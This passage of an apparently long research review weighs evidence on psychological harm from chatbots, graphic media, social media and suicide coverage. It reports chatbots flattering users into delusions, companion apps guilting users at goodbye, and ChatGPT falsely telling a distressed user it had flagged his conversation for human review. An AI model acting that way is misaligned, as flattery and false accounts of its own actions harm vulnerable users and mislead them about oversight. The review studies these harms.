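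Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed moderators who weren't selected in this way, and found that those who saw distressing content more often had more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma. Moderators mostly don't choose what appears in their queue, so it's harder to argue that they were already distressed and sought out disturbing material, the standard objection to studies of the public. But the work has other pressures, including low pay and strict targets, and a moderator may watch more horrible videos in a week than most people see in their lives.

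### Why correlation with exposure doesn't settle causation

People who were already frightened may watch more news. Holman and colleagues found something similar after the Islamic State group released videos of its members beheading journalists in 2014. Americans who chose to watch at least part of one reported more past exposure to violence and more fear of terrorism. Something else, such as having a friend in the affected city, could also cause both the viewing and the stress.

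Faulty memory may also have skewed the French results. The researchers asked people in June 2016 how much coverage they had watched the previous November, and those who were still upset may have remembered watching more than they did. The hour counts are also imprecise. *Shared social identity and media transmission of trauma*, the Pulse study, added up time across five types of media, so an hour of scrolling in front of the television counted as two.

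Holman and colleagues have decent replies to some of these objections. They adjusted for participants' mental health before the events, which they had data on for many of them, and they also found the association in people with no previous problems. But a psychiatric history doesn't record how scared someone felt on the day of the bombing, and that fear could have kept them watching.

An experiment that randomly assigned people to see or avoid graphic coverage would help show how it affects them. Existing experiments mostly use fictional violence or small groups of students, and measure reactions such as anger or disgust, which may pass in minutes.

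By contrast, *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, a study of the Boston bombing, tested participants repeatedly in a laboratory and found that they were less distressed and startled less easily after periods with more coverage of the marathon. Only the startle result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study measured how much coverage had appeared in the two weeks before each visit, not how much each person had watched, and later coverage may have focused more on recovery than on violence. Its findings are therefore compatible with Holman's, but they are a good reason not to assume that more hours of news always cause more harm.

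Overall, graphic coverage probably does make some people worse, and the published associations probably overstate how much.

### Could either reach catastrophic scale?

OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. At the rate in the FBI's figures, about 1.3 million sextortion victims would result in 2,000 suicides. That is a hundred times the number of known victims in those 18 months, but automated blackmail could conceivably reach that many people.

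Injuries short of death could reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm much sooner. If Grok's images did depict 160,000 women, and 2% of them (an invented rate) developed lasting PTSD, nine days of one product feature would have caused 3,200 cases. Whether this counts as severe harm would then depend almost entirely on whether PTSD is a "grave injury", which OpenAI hasn't specified.

Even so, these would be 3,200 separate injuries, which wouldn't overwhelm hospitals or set off further disasters as a pandemic would. The company could prevent more by switching off the feature, but it couldn't undo those already done, because nobody can recall every copy of an image. A rule against launching such a feature without testing it first would fit this kind of harm well, while a framework built to prevent sudden catastrophes fits it badly.

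Traumatic synthetic content could reach far more people at once than coordinated harassment. After the September 11 attacks, 17% of Americans outside New York City reported symptoms of acute stress, and 6% still had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms six months later. A convincing fake of an attack probably wouldn't have the same effect for long, because the authorities would expose it within hours or days, whereas people after September 11 feared another real attack. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct the error. Jones and Silver (2020) analyzed Twitter posts from the time and found that anxious language rose during the alert and took up to about two days to settle.

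Synthetic footage seems more likely to do serious harm during a real war or attack, when people are already frightened and can't easily check what they see. But genuine footage is usually plentiful then, so it would be very hard to tell how much of the harm came from AI.

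## How much psychological harm comes from ordinary chatbot use?

Ordinary chatbot use has probably done serious harm to some people, but month-long trials find little or no effect on the average user's mental health. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people it has harmed. Companies can count the users who show signs of distress, but a conversation rarely reveals whether the chatbot caused the distress.

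### How a chatbot can strengthen a delusion

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a chatbot can take the place of one of those people. Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her:

1. Before she ever uses the chatbot, its developer has trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that support what they already believe, so the model has learned to agree.
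2. She writes that a conversation stopped when she walked into the office kitchen. The model replies that her suspicion sounds reasonable. The reply is fluent and confident, so she treats it as an independent opinion.
3. She watches her colleagues more closely and comes back with more "evidence", which she now describes as fact.
4. The model's next answer depends on the conversation so far, which by now consists largely of her suspicions and its own agreement. It agrees more firmly, and she goes back to watching her colleagues.

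A friend would probably get bored, argue with the user or phone her sister. A chatbot is available all night, and if it objects, the user can start a new conversation. In an interview for Northeastern University's *AI-human relationships are real and come with real consequences, researchers find*, network scientist Andreia Sofia Teixeira calls the result an "echo chamber of one".

There is good experimental evidence that chatbots' agreement affects the people who use them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which had been modified to be less agreeable. People who got flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated those answers more highly, so a model trained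 on such ratings would learn to flatter even more.

The evidence for the full loop is weaker. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a more or less paranoid user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so it was expected that those chatbots would do so.

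The loop is likely to be most dangerous for people who already form confident beliefs on little evidence, as people with psychosis often do, and for people who have nobody around to disagree with them. Two of the paper's authors work in British mental health clinics and report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

### A million words with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 are probably the best-documented example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got Brooks's permission to analyze the transcripts, which exceed a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading Brooks that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It treated signals from his "future self" as evidence that he couldn't die.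 ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency.

When Brooks realized that none of this was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident, but OpenAI later confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact on him. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

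The transcripts closely match the proposed loop. They also suggest that OpenAI could have caught the problem, because Adler found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

We can't estimate from one case how often this happens. Brooks might have had a crisis that spring anyway, though it is hard to see how he would have had this particular one without a chatbot.

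### How companionship can become dependence

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people can come to depend on a chatbot through routine use, without setting out to. They question the usual picture of a lonely user who goes looking for comfort. Someone might ask for help with an email to their boss, mention that they dread going to work, and get a kind reply. The next time they feel that way, they may go to the chatbot first.

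*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes users who valued a companion that always answered and had no needs of its own. They could come to judge people by that standard, though people respond more slowly and demand more. Some felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline.

Some products exploit that guilt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye, including appeals to guilt and fear of missing out. The tactics significantly increased engagement.

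None of this separates dependence from enjoying something a lot. Addiction researchers separate the two by distinguishing "liking" from "wanting". A gambler, for example, may want to play more and more while enjoying it less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could produce the same split between wanting and liking. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, altered the internal workings of an open model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

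At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, both by about 6 points. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed this pattern, rising to about one in every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

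That result is worrying for such short conversations, but it describes how people's ratings changed over a month and is not a diagnosis of addiction. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth with the greatest effect.

UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) covers more severe cases, drawn from 334 Reddit posts describing problems such as being unable to stop thinking about a chatbot or becoming anxious when trying to quit. One person reported having chest pain when not chatting. Reddit posts about addiction can't show how common it is, and chatbot addiction isn't yet a clinical diagnosis.

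A companion chatbot is not necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

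OpenAI published an estimate for suicidal planning or intent in October 2025, in addition to its estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment. Platformer converted all three percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes that the percentages stayed the same.

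| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so they can't be added together.

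Much of this distress would exist without ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a random group as large as ChatGPT's 800 million users would include well over two million people with the illness. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously thought about suicide, according to a figure cited by Platformer. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, OpenAI would still find hundreds of thousands of users in crisis every week.

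The low percentages aren't reassuring either. Many people with psychosis never mention their delusions to a chatbot, or mention them in ways that OpenAI's system misses. If ChatGPT had caused even 1% of the 560,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania, it would have harmed 5,600 people.

The system also flags some people who are healthy. OpenAI points out that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 people in a million are psychotic, and a detector finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,450 people, and more than two-thirds of them would not be psychotic.

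To estimate how much psychological harm ChatGPT causes, OpenAI would need a comparison. It could use the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, which it withdrew within days. If signs of mania rose among users who got the update and fell after OpenAI withdrew it, that would be fairly good evidence that the update caused the rise. The October figures include no such comparison.

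### What happens to wellbeing in trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

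On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. The differences between the randomized groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

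In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that talking longer made them lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but some people may still have talked longer because their month was going badly.

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Brooks and ChatGPT, by contrast, exchanged more than 30,000 words a day.

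Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after participants' month of conversations. The effects of warm and cold chatbots on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That may be because political conversations helped people, since those who discussed politics also did better than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. The warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks.

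*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a separate trial from the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. Yet those who had sought advice felt no better or worse than a control group who had chatted about their hobbies. The researchers' filter blocked potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, or about 1%.

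The clearest benefits come from chatbots built to support mental health. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, and found promising reductions in symptoms. Participants felt about as strong a bond with it as patients do with human therapists. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app called Flourish on US college students for six weeks. Its chatbot suggests short wellbeing exercises, and users earn badges and streaks. These rewards resemble features that critics of companion apps call addictive, so a ban on everything habit-forming could also restrict useful products. Scientific American describes an emerging view among researchers that companions can help or harm, depending on the user, the software and how they use it.

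Trials like these can rule out a large effect on the average user, but not severe harm to a few. Suppose a chatbot made one user in a thousand much worse, by 2 SD. The average would move by 0.002 SD, far too little for any of these trials to detect. A trial with 2,000 people would include only about two such users, while a population of 900 million users would include 900,000. Researchers also can't ethically encourage a vulnerable person to spend every night discussing a delusion, so the people most at risk are largely missing from the experiments.

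### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated system to study 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that the conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with values that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values.

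The researchers found severe potential for a distorted view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They consider this a lower limit because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so.

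The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, rather than false information that Claude invented. In one cluster of conversations, users described being stalked or watched, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users sought this reassurance, and most patterns of distortion escalated during the conversation. These conversations are better evidence for the belief loop than the simulations because they involved real people.

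Users were also more likely than usual to rate a conversation positively when it had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that used customer satisfaction to look for harm could therefore conclude that these conversations were going unusually well.

The exact percentages are an imperfect measure of psychological harm. Another Claude model graded the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that Claude rated severe might have seemed only moderate to a person. The study also assessed single conversations rather than people, and a false belief, such as wrongly deciding that a relative is a narcissist, isn't necessarily a sign of illness.

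### What clinicians and reviewers found in 2026

Clinicians have seen more severe cases. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences, which were mostly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Their accounts are good evidence that serious harm happens. But clinicians mostly meet people who are already unwell, and can't know how many others used a chatbot without trouble.

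News coverage is even more selective. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 media articles about 36 reported cases of psychiatric harm from generative AI (Open Forum, *AI chatbots and mental health*). Among the cases whose severity was clearly described, more than half ended in suicide, and psychiatric hospitalization was the next most common outcome. In an article for Stuff (2026), the researchers warn that these proportions reflect what gets reported, not what usually happens. Milder harms, such as a slight increase in paranoia for two weeks, rarely make the news.

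In October, a headline on the news site Futurism said that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026), reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* from Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, and also mentions possible benefits such as a short-term reduction in loneliness. It draws on existing research and is useful for identifying what might go wrong, but it doesn't add a new measurement of how often these harms occur, so the headline claims more than the paper shows.

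Other reviews have the same weakness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* covers 35 studies and proposes a "delusional feedback loop" much like the one Dohnány and colleagues describe. But the 35 include a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers and a 2018 study of a wellbeing app, neither of which provides much evidence about psychosis and modern chatbots. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, nine articles mention a risk of emotional dependence, which doesn't mean that nine studies found it. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats the danger as serious but says that evidence specific to psychosis "remains sparse".

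### The wrongful-death suits

Families have sued several AI companies, alleging that chatbots led people to kill themselves or supported them in doing so. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their teenage son Adam, who had asked ChatGPT for help, died by suicide. Their amended complaint of October 2025 alleged that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm to keep users engaged. A March 2026 suit alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle.

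In February 2026 a court combined several of the mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding in California, but had not yet assigned a judge to coordinate them. The families' lawyers said they would file more cases. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is fair, since a complaint gives only one side, but a trial could also bring out internal documents about what the company knew, which outside researchers cannot get.

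The cause of each death will be hard to establish. Platformer reports that OpenAI has asked the Raines for the eulogies from their son's memorial and a list of everyone who attended. The request suggests that the company intends to look closely at other parts of Adam's life.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a chatbot caused harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29, and whose parents chose not to sue. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, while her real therapist did not know she was suicidal. The log is nearly 1,800 pages long. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people. It may have, but Sophie might not have confided in anyone even without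 it.

### Is it a public health emergency?

Psychologists and campaigners met at the University of North Carolina in October 2026 for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Zak Stein founded the coalition, and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, helped launch it in February. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the meeting as a joint effort by researchers and civil society. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that lawyers and parents also attended.

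SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post about the conference, quotes Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, one of the conference's partners, as saying, "We are in a public health emergency." Hashad is an advocate, and the conference's conclusions were more modest. Participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, including mental illness, dependence and child development. This list of basic questions isn't evidence that an emergency has begun, although one can begin before there is good data, as in the first weeks of an epidemic.

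Experts at a workshop run for the World Health Organization in January 2026 recommended treating generative AI use as a public mental health concern, including the use of products not designed for mental health. This measured position seems about right.

Sceptics object to both the alarm and the term "AI psychosis". James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Wired in 2025 that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, without the other features of psychosis. Someone who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more because they can't sleep or have fallen out with their friends, in which case the heavy use would be a symptom. And people have long had delusions about the technology of their day, such as believing that the radio was sending them messages.

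Unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply to a delusion, add details and suggest what to do next, so it could plausibly make an illness worse even if it didn't start it. MacCabe's point about diagnosis matters for treatment, but a person who loses their job and marriage because of a delusion has suffered serious harm whatever the diagnosis.

The sceptics are probably right that such cases are rare, but rare cases can still add up to a great deal of harm among the users of the largest chatbots. If chatbot use caused one serious breakdown a year for every 100,000 users, most psychiatrists would never knowingly see a case, yet there would be 9,000 breakdowns a year among 900 million users. OpenAI's framework treats thousands of grave injuries as severe harm.

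## What does public health show about psychological harm across whole populations?

A cause that reaches nearly everyone can measurably worsen a population's mental health. COVID-19 probably did this worldwide, and Facebook seems to have done it at American colleges. The average person's mental health usually worsens only slightly, but across millions of people that can mean many extra cases of illness.

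### Depression and anxiety during COVID-19

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how common each major illness is in every country. As part of that study, Santomauro, Mantilla Herrera and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Global prevalence and burden of depressive and anxiety disorders in 204 countries* that the pandemic added 53.2 million cases of major depression (a 27.6% increase) and 76.2 million cases of anxiety disorders (a 25.6% increase) in 2020. The estimated increases were largest among women and young people.

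Most of these cases are estimates from a model, because nobody surveyed the whole world during the lockdowns. The researchers found 48 studies that compared depression or anxiety before and during the pandemic. They related the changes to local infection rates and to phone data showing reduced movement, then used that relationship to estimate the change everywhere else. The largest estimated rise in depression, 37%, was in North Africa and the Middle East, where none of the 48 studies took place. Only three studies used diagnostic instruments, and the others used screening questionnaires, which flag many people who don't have a disorder.

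Sun, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of mental health symptoms before and during the covid-19 pandemic*, reached a much less alarming conclusion. They reviewed 137 studies that followed largely the same people from before the pandemic into 2020. In the general population, symptoms of depression worsened by 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary), which the researchers call minimal. Anxiety worsened by 0.05 SD, too little to distinguish from no change. Among women, both worsened by about 0.2 SD. But most of the studies had low response rates, and people who are struggling may be less likely to answer a survey. *A hidden pandemic?* pools earlier reviews and reports larger changes, 0.20 SD for depression and 0.29 SD for anxiety.

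Depression probably did rise in 2020, but the figure of 53 million is less certain than it looks.

It also seems to have stayed high. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026), from the latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, puts depression 24.1% above its 2019 level in 2020 and 24.5% above in 2023. Anxiety disorders rose from 21.5% to 47.1% above their 2019 level. The pandemic alone can't easily explain why anxiety kept climbing after most restrictions had ended. In HealthDay's *Mental health disorders now no 1 cause of disability worldwide*, lead author Damian Santomauro suggests that lingering pandemic stress may be only part of the cause, along with older problems such as poverty, violence and weaker social ties. ChatGPT also became popular in 2023, but nobody could work out its effect from these totals because so much else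 was changing.

Santomauro and colleagues cite a study of 21 countries that found no significant increase in suicides between April and July 2020. In Japan, suicides fell by 14% in the first five months of the pandemic and then rose by 16% between July and October. Anyone counting only suicides that spring would have missed the millions of additional people who were probably depressed.

### Trauma after September 11

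Trauma can fade much faster. In *Trends of Probable Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in New York City*, Galea, Vlahov and colleagues (2003) ran three telephone surveys in the six months after the September 11 attacks, asking a new random sample each time about PTSD symptoms related to the attacks.

| Time since the attacks | Probable PTSD, Manhattan south of 110th Street | Probable PTSD, all of New York City |
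|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.5% | Not surveyed |
| 4 months | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Even 1.5% of the city's adults is about 91,000 people. Another 5.3%, or 322,000, had some of the symptoms but not enough for probable PTSD. Some of these people had been nowhere near the World Trade Center, though they may have lost a friend or a job.

PTSD was much more common among people closer to the attacks. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors*, a review, reports that 13.2% of lower Manhattan residents and 19.3% of passersby in a survivors' registry had PTSD in 2003–04, rising to 16.3% and 23.2% three years later. Another review, described in *Anxiety, Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder after Terrorist Attacks*, suggests that PTSD among highly exposed people may have peaked five or six years after the attacks. So although PTSD declined citywide, a smaller group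 stayed ill or became ill later.

The aftermath of a disaster may affect people's mental health as much as the disaster itself. *Prevalence of Potentially Traumatic Events, Other Life Events and Subsequent Reactions* includes figures from two other disasters. Among 596 people screened after the 2005 London bombings, the share with probable PTSD fell from 51% at around seven months to 9% at 22 months. After Hurricane Katrina, the rate in the New Orleans area changed little in a year, from 25.9% to 24.1%, and in the rest of the sample it rose from 11.8% to 20.0%. A likely reason is that the bombings were over in a day, while many of Katrina's victims spent the following year without a home or a job. If so, a single shocking fake video should do less lasting damage than a product that people keep using while it harms them.

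### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook is a better guide to what a communication technology can do than disasters and pandemics, which kill people and destroy livelihoods. It is useful to study because it spread in stages, starting at Harvard in February 2004 and opening to other colleges before admitting the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

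Researchers compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. If a weak economy was making all students miserable, both groups would get worse together. If one college had always had unhappier students, they would have been unhappy before Facebook too, so this would not affect the measured change. Any remaining difference is probably due to Facebook, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

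Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job. The harm grew with time on the platform, at least over the first two and a half years. The students most prone to mental illness also became more likely to report a diagnosis of depression or use of antidepressants, which suggests that some of the harm was serious enough to need treatment. (These answers came from the same survey, so they are self-reported too.)

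Unfavorable comparison with other students seems to have been the main cause. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who might have felt left out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank.

Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure deserves much less weight, because it depends on strong assumptions and extends a result from 2004–2006 to a period when Facebook and its users changed a great deal.

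Early Facebook was a fairly simple website with no news feed, and nobody was using it to attack students' mental health. It would almost certainly have passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have also run experiments in which they pay people to stop using social media. For *The welfare effects of social media* (2020), researchers recruited 2,844 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those people reported greater well-being and spent more time with family and friends, but they also watched more television alone and knew less about the news.

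Two of the same researchers helped lead a much larger study before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The six-week group reported a better emotional state than the one-week group, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

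A headline on the economics blog Marginal Revolution asked the obvious question: *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025)

There is a good case that leaving Facebook or Instagram improves people's emotional state only a little. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effect seemed to be larger among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The average psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. Young Americans' emotional state, measured on a different index, worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, so an effect of 0.060 SD would account for only about a sixth of the decline.

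Studies of correlations have led to similar skepticism. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This sounds negligible, but it implies that a teenager whose use is one SD above average has well-being about 0.06 SD lower. That is about the size of the Facebook effect in the 2025 trial, so part of the dispute is over how to describe a similar number. (The survey result still doesn't show that technology caused the difference.)

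The trial may also understate the effects of social media. Both groups left Facebook for the first week, so it measured only five extra weeks of absence. Participants spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, so the trial mainly compared Facebook with those apps. Their friends also stayed on Facebook, and a person who leaves alone may miss invitations and still lives among people whose habits the platform has changed. Braghieri and colleagues could measure the effect on a whole college, which may be one reason their result was larger, although the periods, users and measures also differed.

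Trials of chatbots have the same weakness. If many teenagers start confiding in chatbots instead of each other, a teenager who never uses one may have fewer friends to talk to. An experiment that gives chatbots to individuals would not measure this effect.

Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, and the results differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to be careful with findings such as the link between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, where the true effect could be smaller or larger than the correlation suggests.

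### Suicides after media coverage

Suicide research provides the strongest evidence that content can cause deaths. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* describes a meta-analysis of 31 studies, in which the risk of suicide rose by 13% after extensive media reporting of a suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. People's choice of the method they had just read about is hard to explain by general sadness or a bad economy, though either could raise the total number of suicides.

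*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports about a celebrity's suicide. Women and younger people were more likely to be affected.

*Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* estimates that the United States had about 1,800 more suicides than expected between the actor's death in August 2014 and the end of that year, an increase of about 10%. His death and the coverage of it may therefore have caused, in five months, close to the thousands of deaths that OpenAI counts as severe harm, though some of the extra suicides could have had other causes.

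Studies of a few famous cases probably exaggerate the usual effect. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers may pick the deaths that seemed to have the biggest impact. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* describes a broader study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan, which found a rise in suicides of only 4.7%. The effect also seems to hold mainly for entertainers and political figures.

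*The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* reports that suicides tend to rise in proportion to the amount, duration and prominence of media coverage of a suicide. They rise more when most of the coverage is sensational or gives details of the method. This suggests that the coverage has an effect of its own, although that effect is hard to separate from the effect of a celebrity's death, which many fans would grieve however carefully journalists wrote about it.

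Careful reporting may save lives. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. According to *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), reports that describe a method are associated with more suicides, while those about people coping with a crisis are associated with fewer. The protective effect is less certain than the harm because the evidence for it is correlational, and stories about coping may appear at different times or reach different readers.

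The same distinction probably applies to chatbots. A capable model could describe either a method of suicide or a way to get through a crisis, so it matters which it tends to offer someone already thinking about suicide.

### How a small average shift creates many cases

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated the question of why one person gets ill while another doesn't from the question of why a population has as much illness as it does. The answers can differ. For example, genes may explain why one heavy drinker gets liver disease and another doesn't, while the price of alcohol helps explain how many people drink heavily.

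*Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, an editorial that applies Rose's argument to psychiatry, points out that most people at high risk stay well, and that most cases occur among people who weren't at conspicuous risk because that group is far larger.

In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) analysed data from 52 populations in 32 countries. They found that a population's average blood pressure or alcohol consumption predicted how many of its people had extreme values. Groups of British adults with worse average scores on a psychiatric questionnaire likewise had more people above its cut-off.

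The Facebook result shows how the arithmetic works:

1. Give everyone a score for psychological symptoms, and set a diagnostic cut-off so that 10% of people are above it. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the average.
2. Raise everyone's score by 0.085 SD. The cut-off is now only about 1.20 SD above the new average.
3. In a normal distribution, about 11.6% of people are beyond that point. This is roughly 1.6 million more people per 100 million.

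Hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.085 SD in themselves. Most people who cross the threshold for a case would already have been close to it, so many of the new cases would be mild.

The result also depends on where the cut-off is:

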